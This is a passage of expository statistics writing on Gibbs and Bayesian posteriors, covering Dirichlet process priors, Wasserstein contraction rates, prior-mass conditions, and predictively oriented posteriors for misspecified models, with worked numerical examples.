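When every a_i is 1, all lists are equally likely. When the a_i are well below 1, the density is highest near the edges, so a typical list puts most of its weight on a few points.

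The Dirichlet process extends this to infinite spaces. It is defined by a base measure G_0 on K and a number α > 0. For any partition of K into finitely many cells S_1, …, S_N, the random weights P(S_1), …, P(S_N) follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αG_0(S_1), …, αG_0(S_N). The weight of any set A therefore has mean G_0(A) and variance G_0(A)(1 − G_0(A))/(α+1), so a large α keeps P close to G_0.

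A draw P consists of infinitely many separate points with weights, even if G_0 is the uniform distribution on an interval. The first point comes from G_0 at random and gets a random share of the total mass. Each later point also comes from G_0 at random and gets a random share of the mass that remains. With α = 1 each share is uniform between 0 and 1, so the first point gets half the mass on average and the second a quarter.

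Two independent draws then have no points in common, so the hypotheses have no densities with respect to a shared reference measure and the log loss is undefined. *Wasserstein posterior contraction rates in non-dominated Bayesian nonparametric models* (Camerlenghi, Dolera and colleagues, 2022) studies ordinary Bayesian inference in such models, where a posterior exists but Bayes' formula does not give it. For the Dirichlet process the posterior is explicit. The predictive distribution of the next data point is a mixture of G_0, with weight α/(α+n), and the empirical measure P_n, with weight n/(α+n). P_n puts weight 1/n on each data point. A Gibbs posterior also needs no densities, because it uses a loss in place of the likelihood.

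### A loss that is not a sum over data points

The 1-Wasserstein distance W_1(P, Q) is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn P into Q. Formally, it is the infimum of the average distance between x and y, over all joint distributions of (x, y) in which x has distribution P and y has distribution Q. For example, the W_1 distance between point masses at 0.3 and 0.4 is 0.1. On an interval, W_1 is the area between the cumulative distribution functions of P and Q.

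Mildner uses W_1(P, P_n) as the training loss, so the Gibbs posterior is proportional to exp(−λW_1(P, P_n)) π(dP). This loss is not an average of losses on single data points. For example, if P puts half its mass on 0 and half on 1, and the data are one 0 and one 1, then P = P_n and the loss is zero. But the distance from P to a point mass at either data point is 1/2, so averaging the two distances would give 1/2. We therefore can't bound this loss by applying Hoeffding's lemma to n independent terms.

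The triangle inequality replaces it. Write w_n for W_1(P_n, μ), the distance between the empirical measure and the truth. For every P at once,

|W_1(P, P_n) − W_1(P, μ)| ≤ w_n.

As w_n tends to zero, the training loss tends to W_1(P, μ), which serves as the excess risk. B_r is now the set of measures within Wasserstein distance r of μ.

This argument works for any ergodic process, even if the data are dependent. Ergodic means that long-run averages along one sequence match averages under μ. Mildner's example is the even process, which has two hidden states, A and B. From A the process always moves to B, and from B it moves to A or stays put with equal probability. It outputs 0 when the state changes and 1 when it doesn't, so zeros come in blocks of even length. The process is not Markov of any order, because the next symbol can depend on whether the current run of zeros has odd or even length,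 however long the run is.

Here K is the set of infinite sequences of zeros and ones, and two sequences that first differ after k matching symbols are 2^(−k) apart. The unknown μ is the law of the entire process, and the i-th data point is the sequence from step i onwards. We can observe only finitely many symbols, but cutting a data point off after k symbols moves it by at most 2^(−k).

### The prior mass of a Wasserstein ball

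A base measure G_0 is Ahlfors regular with dimension d if, for some constant C ≥ 1, every ball of radius r centred in K satisfies

r^d/C ≤ G_0(ball) ≤ C·r^d, for all r up to the diameter of K.

The uniform distribution has d = 1 on an interval and d = 2 on a square. For the binary sequences, taking G_0 to be fair coin flips gives d = 1, since a ball of radius 2^(−k) fixes the first k symbols. The density 2x on [0,1] fails the condition, because a ball of radius r at 0 has mass r² while balls elsewhere have mass of order r.

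Under this condition, Mildner proves that for every target measure and every small δ,

−log π(B_δ) ≤ C_0·δ^(−d)·log(1/δ).

The proof works by counting cells and extends a bound from Nguyen's *Convergence of latent mixing measures in finite and infinite mixture models* (2011).

1. Choose as many points of K as possible that are at least δ apart, and call their number N. The balls of radius δ/2 around them are disjoint and each has mass at least (δ/2)^d/C, so N is at most C(2/δ)^d. Assigning every point of K to the nearest chosen point divides K into N cells, each at most 2δ across.

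2. Let m_i be the mass that P gives to cell i, and p_i the mass that the target gives it. Match as much mass as possible within each cell, which costs at most 2δ. The leftover mass, ½Σ|m_i − p_i|, travels at most the diameter of K. Therefore

   W_1(P, target) ≤ 2δ + ½·diam(K)·Σ|m_i − p_i|.

3. It remains to bound the probability that all the cell weights are close to their targets. Label the cells so that the last one has the largest target weight. It is enough that each of the other N−1 weights lies within a small η of its target, with η of order δ/N or 1/N², whichever is smaller. The last weight then takes up the slack.

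4. For small δ every Dirichlet parameter αG_0(S_i) is at most 1, so each factor m_i^(αG_0(S_i)−1) in the density is at least 1. Integrating gives a probability of at least

   Γ(α)·η^(N−1)·Π αG_0(S_i).

Each cell contributes the factors η and αG_0(S_i). Both are powers of δ up to constants, so each cell adds a multiple of log(1/δ) to the negative logarithm. With about δ^(−d) cells, the total is of order δ^(−d)·log(1/δ).

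On [0,1] with uniform G_0 and α = 1, we can use N equal intervals and set η = 1/(N(N−1)). The two terms of the transport bound are then at most 1/N each, which gives

−log π(B_(2/N)) ≤ (N−1)·log(N(N−1)) + N·log N.

The bound is 173 at radius 0.1 and 3,167 at radius 0.01. Dividing the radius by ten multiplies the bound by 18, because there are ten times as many cells and each contributes 1.8 times as much.

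The bound holds for every target, but some targets are far easier, meaning that the prior puts much more mass near them. If μ is a point mass inside the interval, a measure drawn from the prior only has to put nearly all of its mass near one point, and π(B_r) is at least about r²/2. At r = 0.1 that is 0.005, compared with the guaranteed e^(−173). But no prior makes every target easy. Divide [0,1] into m intervals and put mass 1/m at either the left end or the midpoint of each. By the coding argument used for the tents, at least 2^(m/8) of these measures are pairwise at least 1/(16m) apart. Under any prior, disjoint balls around them have total mass at most 1, so −log π(B_r) is at least 0.0026/r for some target. On the interval, the Dirichlet process's worst-case −log π(B_r) is therefore within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any prior can achieve.

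### The contraction rate

A measure at distance t or more from μ has training loss at least t − w_n, and a measure within δ of μ has training loss at most δ + w_n. Comparing the two contributions to the Gibbs posterior shows that its mass beyond distance t is at most

exp(−λ(t − δ − 2w_n)) / π(B_δ).

If the exponential prior-mass condition from function spaces holds, −log π(B_δ) ≤ λδ, then this is at most exp(−λ(t − 2δ − 2w_n)), which is negligible once t is a few times larger than both δ and w_n. Here the condition becomes C_0·δ^(−d)·log(1/δ) ≤ λδ, which holds for δ of order (log λ/λ)^(1/(d+1)).

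Mildner's theorem gives the same rate. Suppose w_n is eventually below a deterministic sequence r_n that decreases to zero. For some constant A > 2, let

ε_n = A·max( r_n, (log λ/λ)^(1/(d+1)) ).

Then for almost every data sequence, the posterior mass of the measures within Mε_n of μ tends to 1 for every large enough M. If G_0 has full support on K, the posterior still converges to μ without Ahlfors regularity, but the theorem gives no rate.

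This is a large-sample contraction result, not a finite-sample risk bound. It holds for all n beyond a threshold that depends on the data sequence, and the theorem gives no bound on that threshold. For dependent data, w_n can also shrink arbitrarily slowly.

For this particular loss, the PAC-Bayes argument does give a finite-sample bound. The Gibbs posterior minimises the average training loss plus KL/λ, so comparing it with the prior restricted to B_δ and applying the triangle inequality twice gives

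E_{ρ_λ}[W_1(P, μ)] ≤ 2w_n + δ + log(1/π(B_δ))/λ.

For n = 10,000 independent points on [0,1], the average of w_n is at most 1/(2√n) = 0.005, and w_n exceeds 0.02 with probability below 0.02. If w_n ≤ 0.02 and λ = n, choosing the best δ gives a bound of 0.133. By comparison, a draw from the prior is at an average distance of 0.23 from μ when μ is uniform.

Raising λ to n² lowers the bound to 0.041, almost all of which comes from w_n. Unlike in noisy classification, where it ruined the Gibbs posterior, a learning rate far above n does no harm here because the training loss is within w_n of its limit for every hypothesis simultaneously. A bad measure therefore cannot have a low training loss by chance.

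The table below gives the powers of n for λ = n, up to logarithmic factors. The last column assumes independent data from a μ that spreads over all of K.

| Dimension d | Prior term, Gibbs posterior | Extra term for the ordinary posterior, Camerlenghi and colleagues | Empirical measure, w_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) |
| 3 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/8) | n^(−1/3) |
| 10 | n^(−1/11) | n^(−1/22) | n^(−1/10) |

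Camerlenghi and colleagues also divide K into cells, but they bound the posterior mean and variance of each cell's weight instead of its prior probability. They warn that their general rate may not be sharp, and on the unit interval it isn't. The ordinary posterior's cumulative distribution function has standard deviation at most 1/(2√(n+α+1)) at each point. With w_n and the small pull towards G_0 included, the average distance from μ to a draw from that posterior is about 0.01 when n = 10,000 and α = 1. The Gibbs posterior has no advantage on this task. It is included here to show that the theory covers losses that are not sums and data that are not independent.

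In ten dimensions, halving the prior term takes about 2,000 times as much data. Goyal and Póczos (2026), in *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, argue that such rates are too pessimistic for real data. They cite two estimates of the effective dimension of images in a standard dataset, one of at most 19 and the other of at most 43. Even with 19 dimensions and two derivatives of smoothness, the worst-case rate is n^(−2/23), so reducing the error tenfold takes more than 10¹¹ times as many samples. They instead assume that μ comes from a known prior that groups distributions into well-separated clusters, and they measure the average error over that prior. If the prior has "sparse dimension" k, the average error in total variation is of order √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The upper bound also requires bounded likelihood ratios. The Dirichlet-process bound, by contrast, holds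 for every μ on K.

### Equivalent forms of the condition

Mildner also asks whether a different prior-mass condition could give a better rate. Let g(P) be the limiting excess loss, which is W_1(P, μ) in the example. The classical condition requires enough prior mass on hypotheses with small g, and there are two apparently weaker alternatives.

- Classical: the hypotheses with g ≤ aε have prior mass at least exp(−bλε).
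- Averaged: some set with prior mass at least exp(−bλε) has average g of at most aε, though a few of its members may be poor.
- Rearranged: rank all hypotheses from best to worst. The best fraction v of the prior has average g of at most aε, for some v ≥ exp(−bλε).

The classical version implies the averaged one, because every member of its set has g ≤ aε. The averaged version implies the rearranged one, because no set of prior mass v has a lower average than the best fraction v. The rearranged version implies the classical one with different constants, because if the best fraction v has average g of at most aε, then at least half of it has g ≤ 2aε. For example, if the best 1% of the prior has average excess loss 0.05, at least 0.5% of the prior has excess loss at most 0.1. The three conditions are equivalent up to doubling a and halving the prior mass, which adds log 2 to the exponent. A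 better choice of set can improve the constants but not the rate.

### Too little prior mass

The prior can also put too little mass near the optimum for any learning rate to help. Suppose that, for every hypothesis, the average over samples of exp(−λ·excess training loss) grows no faster than e^(κλ). Let h* be the smallest limiting excess loss, relative to the truth, in the prior's support. If a set has prior mass at most e^(−γλ) with γ > h* + κ, its posterior mass tends to zero, because its contribution to the normalising constant averages at most e^((κ−γ)λ) over samples, while the whole constant is at least about e^(−h*λ).

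This lets a proof discard badly behaved hypotheses of tiny prior mass. If the set is instead a shrinking neighbourhood of the best hypotheses, it shows that the posterior leaves that neighbourhood, so some control of prior mass is necessary. Mildner does not settle the case where the prior mass lies between e^(−γλ) and the sufficient level e^(−bλε).

The same fact refutes a 2009 theorem by Cosma Shalizi on posterior contraction rates for dependent data and misspecified models. Mildner gives a coin-flipping counterexample. The true probability of heads is 1/2, and the prior on θ in [1/4, 3/4] has density proportional to exp(−|θ − 1/2|^(−m)) with m > 2. This prior satisfies all of Shalizi's assumptions, so the theorem implies that the Bayes posterior concentrates where the KL divergence from the truth is at most n^(−2/m). But that neighbourhood has prior mass of order exp(−2^(m/2)·n) or less,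 and its posterior mass tends to zero.

With m = 4 and a million flips, the neighbourhood reaches only about 0.02 either side of 1/2. The log-likelihood loss is about 2n(θ − 1/2)², and adding the penalty from the prior gives a minimum at distance n^(−1/6) = 0.1 from 1/2, so the posterior concentrates near 0.4 or 0.6. It still converges to 1/2, but more slowly than the rate in the theorem. Shalizi's proof establishes a bound that holds for each fixed tolerance after some random time, then lets the tolerance shrink without controlling how late those times become.

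### What else a rate needs

Prior mass near the optimum is not sufficient for a rate. Mildner's general theorem takes a deterministic λ that grows faster than log n, with λε tending to infinity, and it has these further requirements:

- The average over samples of exp(−λ·excess training loss) grows at most exponentially in λ. A few hypotheses may violate this if their prior mass is small enough.
- Outside a well-behaved set of hypotheses, the sieve, the prior mass is at most a constant times e^(−γλ), with γ large enough for the posterior to ignore the rest.
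- Inside the sieve, few bad hypotheses look good. Among hypotheses with excess loss between jε and (j+1)ε, those whose training loss understates it by more than u have prior mass at most a constant times exp(−pλu), for some p > 1. This must hold whenever u is at least a fixed fraction, below 1, of jε.
- The training loss, averaged over the near-optimal hypotheses, exceeds its expected value by more than a multiple of ε at only finitely many sample sizes.

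With the Wasserstein loss, all four follow from the triangle inequality. The sieve is the whole space, and the training loss is never above the excess loss and at most 2w_n below it.

In the noisy classification example, the prior gave a tenth of its mass to the best classifier, but it also gave about exp(−0.31n) to bad classifiers with error 0.27 and no training errors. At λ = 2.2n, the requirement on understated losses limits the mass on these bad classifiers to at most exp(−0.59n), so the prior doesn't meet it.

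The link between data and hypotheses can also slow learning. Nguyen studies data that are noisy versions of points drawn from an unknown measure G with k atoms. Under a prior on such measures, the prior mass within a given radius of G is a power of that radius, and the prior-mass condition holds at a radius of order √(log n/n). Yet the posterior for G contracts only at n^(−1/4), up to logarithms, in the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances. The rate is slower because two such measures at distance r can produce data distributions whose squared Hellinger distance is only of order r⁴, which makes them hard to tell apart from the sample. In one dimension, no method achieves a better rate than n^(−1/4), up to logarithms.

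### Posteriors with infinite divergence from the prior

A posterior that has a density with respect to the prior π can still have infinite divergence from π if the density has a sharp enough spike. Mildner shows that a Gibbs posterior's divergence from π is finite exactly when the prior average of R·log R is finite, where R = exp(−λ·training loss).

Bayes' rule can produce such a posterior. Let θ be a point on a circle of circumference 1, and let each observation be θ plus noise u between 0 and 1, with density

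q(u) = 1/(u·(1 + log(1/u))²).

This density integrates to 1. Under a uniform prior, the posterior after one observation x has density q(x − θ), where x − θ wraps around the circle. It puts 10% of its mass within e^(−9) of x. Its KL divergence from the prior is ∫q·log q. Substituting v = 1 + log(1/u) turns this into the integral of (v − 1 − 2·log v)/v² from 1 to infinity, which is infinite because the integrand behaves like 1/v for large v. The KL divergence stays infinite with more observations, since each one adds a spike of the same kind.

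The central step of the PAC-Bayes derivation fails here. That step shows that the Gibbs posterior minimises average training loss plus KL/λ, but the average training loss is −∞ and the divergence is +∞, so their sum is undefined. The posterior is still well defined, and the growth condition holds because the likelihood ratio of any θ to the truth averages to 1 over samples. The problem does not arise in the Dirichlet-process example, where the Wasserstein loss lies between 0 and the diameter of K, so the divergence is at most λ·diam(K).

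Mildner writes the posterior mass of the bad hypotheses as the ratio N/D used earlier and bounds N and D directly, without evaluating the divergence of the posterior.

For N, it handles the hypotheses outside the sieve by averaging over samples, as above. It splits those inside the sieve into shells according to their excess loss. In the shell around jε, the training loss exceeds that of the best hypotheses by at least a fixed fraction c of the excess loss, except on a set of hypotheses with exponentially small prior mass. The shell therefore contributes at most a constant times exp(−cλjε) relative to the best hypotheses, and summing over the shells gives a geometric series.

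For D, let E be the set of near-optimal hypotheses. Dropping everything outside E can only lower D, and Jensen's inequality then gives

log D ≥ log π(E) − λ·(average excess training loss over E under the prior).

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality applied to the prior restricted to E, whose divergence from the full prior, −log π(E), is finite for any posterior. The proof therefore still uses the restricted prior from the PAC-Bayes argument, but no longer needs to evaluate the variational formula at the posterior, the step that fails.

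## The predictive risk of the averaged predictor

Most of the rates so far bound the risk of the randomised predictor. For a convex loss they also bound the risk of the averaged predictor, but they do not show how much lower its risk could be. When no single hypothesis fits the data well, an average of several can have a much lower risk than the best of them, but averaging over a Gibbs posterior captures little of this gain.

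### The Jensen gap

Let each hypothesis θ be a probability distribution P_θ for the next data point, and let P_ρ be the mixture of all of them under ρ. A scoring rule S(P, x) is a loss for predicting the distribution P when the outcome is x. It is proper if the true distribution P_0 has the lowest expected score. The log loss is one example. Write

D(P) = E[S(P, x)] − E[S(P_0, x)]

for the divergence of P from the truth, which is never negative. The excess risk of θ is then D(P_θ) − D(P_θ*).

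If S is convex in P, Jensen's inequality gives S(P_ρ, x) ≤ E_ρ[S(P_θ, x)]. The Jensen gap, Δ(ρ, x), is the right side minus the left, or how much lower the averaged predictor's score is than the average score of the individual predictors.

Kernel scores have an especially simple gap. Choose a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity between two outcomes, and let X and X′ be independent draws from P. The score is

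S(P, x) = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, x)],

and its divergence is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between P and P_0. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, show that the Jensen gap is then the same for every outcome x:

Δ(ρ) = ½·E[MMD²(P_θ, P_θ′)], with θ and θ′ independent draws from ρ.

The gap is zero for a point mass and grows as the hypotheses under ρ disagree more.

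### Two normals and one mean

Suppose the model is P_θ = N(θ, 1), the truth is an equal mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), and the prior is uniform on [−2, 2]. With the kernel exp(−(x−y)²/4), the integrals have closed forms:

MMD²(P_a, P_b) = √2·(1 − exp(−(a−b)²/8))

D(P_θ) = [1.803 − exp(−(θ−1)²/8) − exp(−(θ+1)²/8)]/√2.

The best single model is θ = 0, halfway between the two groups.

| Predictor | Divergence from the truth |
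|---|---|
| θ = 0, the best single model | 0.027 |
| θ = 1 alone, or θ = −1 alone | 0.139 |
| Average over the prior, with no data | 0.0010 |
| Equal mixture of θ = −1 and θ = 1 | 0 |

Each component of the perfect mixture is five times worse than θ = 0. A randomised predictor that draws one component for each prediction has average divergence 0.139. The Jensen gap of the mixture is also 0.139, so averaging the components removes all of the divergence.

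### Why a Gibbs posterior settles on one model

The Gibbs posterior minimises E_ρ[S_n(P_θ)] + KL(ρ||π)/λ, where S_n is the average score on the training data. The score term is linear in ρ, so a point mass on the best-fitting θ minimises it. Only the KL term keeps ρ spread out, and its weight 1/λ shrinks as n grows.

In the example, the excess risk near θ = 0 is about 0.117·θ², so at λ = 100 the Gibbs posterior is roughly normal around a point near 0, with standard deviation 0.21. Its randomised predictor has average divergence 0.032, and its averaged predictor has divergence 0.025. Both tend to 0.027 as λ grows. The averaged predictor's divergence under the prior was only 0.0010, so here the data make it worse.

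This behaviour is general. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) proves, for one family of scores, that the posterior concentrates on the parameter with the smallest divergence from the truth and that the predictive distribution converges to the model with that parameter. *Soft Specialists* (2026), which applies the idea to training language models, contrasts the single generalist that average log loss selects with a mixture of complementary predictors.

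Averaging helps only under some kinds of misspecification. Suppose the model is still N(θ, 1) and the truth is N(0, s²). If s² is below 1, a mixture only adds variance to a model that already has too much, so the best single model is also the best mixture. McLatchie and colleagues call this trivial misspecification. If s² is above 1, the mixing distribution N(0, s²−1) reproduces the truth exactly, which they call convex recovery. In intermediate cases, a mixture beats every single model but still misses the truth. The standard Student distribution is an example. A wide spread of means can match its heavy tails, but no mixture matches it exactly, because its Fourier transform shrinks only exponentially in the frequency t, while the Fourier transform of any mixture of unit-variance normals is at most exp(−t²/2) in size.

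### Scoring the mixture

The remedy is to score the prediction that will actually be used. The predictively oriented (PrO) posterior of McLatchie and colleagues minimises

S_n(P_ρ) + KL(ρ||π)/λ

over all distributions ρ. For a kernel score, this objective is the Gibbs objective minus the Jensen gap, so it rewards disagreement among the hypotheses as long as their average fits. The prior is still an ordinary distribution over θ, unlike the Dirichlet process, which is a prior over measures.

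The objective is not linear in ρ, so the Donsker–Varadhan formula no longer gives the minimiser explicitly. For the log loss, Javeed, Kouri and colleagues (2026), in *Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference*, derive an equation for it by convex duality. Their dual problem has only n + 1 variables, however large Θ is. When both problems have solutions and equal optimal values, the density of the PrO posterior ρ with respect to the prior is proportional to

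exp( (λ/n)·Σ p_θ(x_i)/p_ρ(x_i) ).

The Gibbs posterior uses log p_θ(x_i) instead of the ratio p_θ(x_i)/p_ρ(x_i). A log density can be very negative, so a few badly predicted points can eliminate a hypothesis. The ratio is never negative, so a hypothesis that explains half the data well loses little on the other half. The ratio also gives more weight to points that the mixture predicts poorly, because p_ρ(x_i) is in the denominator.

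In the two-normals example, the expected log loss of θ = 0 is 0.5 lower per data point than that of θ = 1. With λ = n = 100, the Gibbs posterior favours θ = 0 by a factor of about exp(50). If p_ρ equals the true density, the ratio p_θ(x)/p_ρ(x) averages to 1 for every θ, and the data no longer favour any hypothesis over another.

The idea of targeting the averaged predictor's risk is older than its name. Andrés Masegosa's *Learning under model misspecification* (2020) tightened the PAC-Bayes bound on the mixture's log loss by subtracting a variance term from the average loss. *PACm-Bayes* (2022), by Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon, scored the average of m sampled densities instead of a single density. McLatchie and colleagues place both among earlier methods that approximated the posterior within a parametric family.

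### The oracle inequality for mixtures

The basic result of McLatchie and colleagues, their Lemma 1, has the form of the earlier oracle inequality. If ρ̂ is the PrO posterior and λ is of order √n/log n, then

E_S[D(P_ρ̂)] ≤ inf over ρ of { D(P_ρ) + KL(ρ||π)/λ } + ν_n.

The divergence of the mixture, D(P_ρ), replaces the average divergence E_ρ[D(P_θ)]. The error term ν_n is log(n)/√n for kernel scores that satisfy a Hoeffding-type condition.

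For kernel scores the proof repeats the four steps of the PAC-Bayes derivation, with pairs of hypotheses in place of single ones. For X from P_θ and X′ from P_θ′, define

L(θ, θ′, x) = E[k(X, X′)] − E[k(X, x)] − E[k(X′, x)].

The average of L over two independent draws from ρ equals S(P_ρ, x). For a fixed pair of draws, L is an ordinary loss, so Hoeffding's lemma applies. The KL divergence of the pair's distribution from the prior on pairs is 2·KL(ρ||π). In the example, L varies with x by at most 1.63, and the argument gives an error term of 2λ/(3n).

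The log loss has no such representation, so McLatchie and colleagues instead assume that, on average over samples, S_n(P_ρ) stays within some r_n of its expected value for all ρ with a density relative to the prior. The error term is then the larger of log(n)/√n and r_n. The assumption is a uniform bound over the whole class of mixtures, which PAC-Bayes arguments usually avoid requiring.

Their main theorem compares the PrO posterior with the Gibbs posterior for the same score. For large enough n, and up to constants:

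- In a well-specified model, the average divergence of the PrO predictor exceeds that of the Gibbs predictor by at most ν_n.
- Under non-trivial misspecification, the PrO predictor has a strictly lower average divergence than the Gibbs predictor, and it comes within ν_n of the best mixture.
- Under convex recovery, its average divergence from the truth is at most ν_n.

The abstract calls this predictive dominance, but the proof covers only large enough n. It requires KL(ρ*||π)/λ + ν_n to be below a quarter of the advantage of the best mixture ρ* over the best single model. If all constants were 1, an advantage of 0.027 would require log(n)/√n to be below 0.007, or about five million examples. With explicit constants, the required n can be much smaller, as in the example.

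### Prior mass for a mixture

Prior mass near θ* no longer gives the right rate. Restricting the prior to B_r produces a mixture whose divergence is at most D(P_θ*) + r, from which we can conclude only that the PrO posterior does about as well as the best single model. In the example, θ = 1 has excess risk 0.112, so B_r excludes it whenever r < 0.112. A uniform prior on [−1/2, 1/2] has enough mass near θ* = 0 to satisfy the old condition, but every mixture of hypotheses in that interval has divergence at least 0.014.

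The perfect mixture puts half its mass on −1 and half on 1. Like any point mass, this mixing distribution has infinite divergence from a continuous prior. The cure is the same as for a single θ*. Spread each half uniformly over an interval of width δ around its point. The density of this ρ_δ is 1/(2δ) on the two intervals and the prior density is 1/4, so

KL(ρ_δ||π) = log(2/δ).

The loss in prediction is tiny because shifts to the left and right nearly cancel in the average, and D(P_ρ_δ) is about 0.00007·δ⁴. At δ = 2 the two intervals fill [−2, 2] and ρ_δ is the prior. Even the crude bound that ignores this cancellation is of order δ², so taking δ² = 1/λ makes the infimum at most of order log(λ)/λ. With λ of order √n up to logarithms, the rate is still 1/√n up to logarithms.

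The guarantees below are for λ = √n and the best δ. The second prior is uniform on [−20, 20]. Its divergence is log(20/δ), and its own prediction is useless, with divergence 0.48.

| n | Prior on [−2, 2] | Prior on [−20, 20] | Averaged Gibbs predictor, prior on [−2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0036 | 0.027 |

The PrO posterior provably beats the Gibbs posterior at 10,000 examples with the narrow prior, mostly because that prior already predicts well. The guarantee requires more data with the wide prior.

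The argument extends to J components with weights ω_1, …, ω_J. Put mass ω_j on the prior restricted to a small neighbourhood B_j of the j-th component. If the neighbourhoods do not overlap, the divergence is

Σ ω_j·log(ω_j/π(B_j)).

The divergence is the weighted average of log(1/π(B_j)) minus the entropy of the weights. If every neighbourhood B_j has prior mass at least (r/c)^d, the divergence is at most d·log(c/r), however many components there are. In an ordinary mixture model with J free parameters, each parameter would add its own term. Each B_j contains the hypotheses whose distribution is close to that of component j, whereas B_r contains those with low risk. In the example, each B_j has prior mass at least 1.19·√r for small r, so the exponent d is 1/2.

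### What the theorems assume

In their detailed section, McLatchie and colleagues require a score that is convex in P, with a jointly convex divergence, and one of the two conditions on random error above. The requirements on the prior differ by result:

| Guarantee | Requirement |
|---|---|
| As good as the best single model, up to ν_n | π(B_r) ≥ (r/c)^d around θ* |
| Within ν_n of the best mixture, and better than Gibbs | Some optimal ρ* has finite KL(ρ*\|\|π) and beats θ* |
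| Recovers the truth, general mixture | The truth equals P_ρ* for some ρ* with finite KL(ρ*\|\|π) |
| Recovers the truth, J components | Prior mass at least (r/c)^d near each component |

The comparison with the Gibbs posterior also uses the condition at θ*. It requires the map from θ to P_θ to be continuous and the model to be identifiable, meaning that different parameters give different distributions.

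The two normals fall under the last row. The formal statement of the recovery theorem lists all the assumptions together, including a finite KL(ρ*||π), which the two point masses violate. The rate still holds because the proof for J components replaces ρ* with restricted priors and never uses the finite divergence.

An appendix gives conditions under which the PrO posterior exists and is unique. The score must be bounded below, and the prior density must be proportional to exp(−U(θ)), where U grows at least quadratically and has a Lipschitz gradient. A Gaussian prior has this form. A uniform prior on an interval does not, but for a bounded kernel score the minimiser still exists because the interval is compact.

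For the PrO posterior itself to converge, and not only its predictions, the distance between two mixing distributions must also be at most a constant times the distance between their mixtures. This condition fails in the example if we measure mixing distributions by the Wasserstein distance and predictions by the MMD. The distribution ρ_δ is at distance δ/4 from the two point masses, while the MMD between the mixtures is about 0.008·δ², so no constant works as δ shrinks. The predictions become good long before the two groups separate. Among the distributions ρ_δ, the best width falls to 1 only when λ is about 3,600, which takes 13 million examples if λ = √n.

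### When no mixing distribution is optimal

Requiring KL(ρ*||π) to be finite is a restriction when the truth lies outside the class of mixtures. Javeed and colleagues construct a case with three possible outcomes and true probabilities (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The parameter θ lies strictly between −1 and 1, the prior is uniform, and the model gives the third outcome probability (1+θ²)/4, which is always below 1/2. The best achievable prediction is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), but it requires equal point masses at −1 and 1, which the parameter space excludes. Any individual θ has a log loss at least 0.048 higher than that prediction, so averaging helps, but the theorem of McLatchie and colleagues does not apply.

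Javeed and colleagues replace ρ* with an approximation profile. Let A(b) be the smallest excess predictive risk that any mixing distribution with divergence at most b from the prior can reach. Their bound on the excess predictive risk is

2G_n + inf over b of { A(b) + b/λ } + (numerical error),

where G_n is the largest difference between the average log loss on the sample and its expected value, over all mixing distributions of finite divergence. In the example, mass spread over intervals of width δ next to the endpoints has divergence log(1/δ) and excess risk about δ/6. They show that A(b) falls like exp(−b)/(3e), so the infimum is of order log(λ)/λ.

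The earlier prior-mass conditions each imply a bound on the profile A(b). For a single best hypothesis, π(B_r) ≥ (r/c)^d implies A(b) ≤ c·exp(−b/d) for large b. Under the exponential condition from function spaces, −log π(B_r) ≤ C·r^(−a), the profile falls at least as fast as b^(−1/a), up to a constant, so the infimum is at most of the usual order λ^(−1/(1+a)).

Javeed and colleagues repeat the calculation with the χ² divergence in place of KL. The penalty for the same spread is then 1/δ − 1 instead of log(1/δ), and A(b) decreases only as 1/b. To reach the rate 1/√n, the penalty weight 1/λ must be 1/n, compared with 1/(√n·log n) for KL. With either penalty, the predictions converge to (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), while the mixing distributions move towards the excluded endpoints and have no limit inside the parameter space.

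### Back to a Gibbs posterior, on many particles

The fixed-point equation makes the PrO posterior hard to sample. The 2025 paper samples it by evolving interacting particles, which needs careful tuning and, if done naively, becomes infeasible in high dimensions. *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (2026) studies how to optimise such particle mixtures.

A more direct route came in October 2026. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, take a tuple of m parameters as a single hypothesis and give it the density

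exp( −mλ·S_n((P_θ_1 + … + P_θ_m)/m) )·π(θ_1)⋯π(θ_m),

up to normalisation. This is an ordinary Gibbs posterior on tuples, with learning rate mλ, and standard samplers apply. At m = 1 it is the usual Gibbs posterior, and as m grows, the distribution of a single particle approaches the PrO posterior. Their risk bound is the earlier one plus a term of order 1/m.

For kernel scores, the extra term comes from averaging a finite sample of hypotheses. If we draw m hypotheses independently from ρ and average them, the expected divergence of the average exceeds D(P_ρ) by exactly Δ(ρ)/m. For the perfect mixture of two normals, this excess is 0.139/m, or about 0.009 when m = 16.

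Under the log loss, the density on tuples is a posterior for an equally weighted mixture of m components, with the likelihood raised to the power α = mλ/n. When α is below 1, the argument for fractional posteriors uses a moment condition instead of a uniform bound over all mixtures. The resulting bound contains the divergence term m·KL(ρ*||π)/((1−α)n) and an approximation term of order 1/m. Both are of order 1/√n when m is of order √n. The drawback is that the divergence is multiplied by m, as in a mixture model with m sets of parameters. If the true distribution is not a mixture of the P_θ, the bound also includes α/(1−α) times the remaining KL divergence.

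When α is a whole number, a sampler can randomly assign copies of each data point to particles and then update all particles in parallel. On crime counts from 85 French regions in the 1830s, with 256 particles, this sampler took about two minutes to produce 4,000 draws, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a general-purpose sampler, took about four hours. With 16 or more particles, the PrO posterior predicted held-out regions significantly better than the Bayes posterior.

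The construction also works for functions. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) uses data in which each outcome follows one of two curves at random. The Bayes posterior concentrates on a compromise curve between the two, while the PrO posterior keeps both. Optimising over distributions on functions reduces exactly to optimising over distributions on n numbers, because the training score depends on a function only through its values at the n inputs. Given those values, the prior's conditional distribution is the optimal choice for the rest of the function, since it adds nothing to the divergence.

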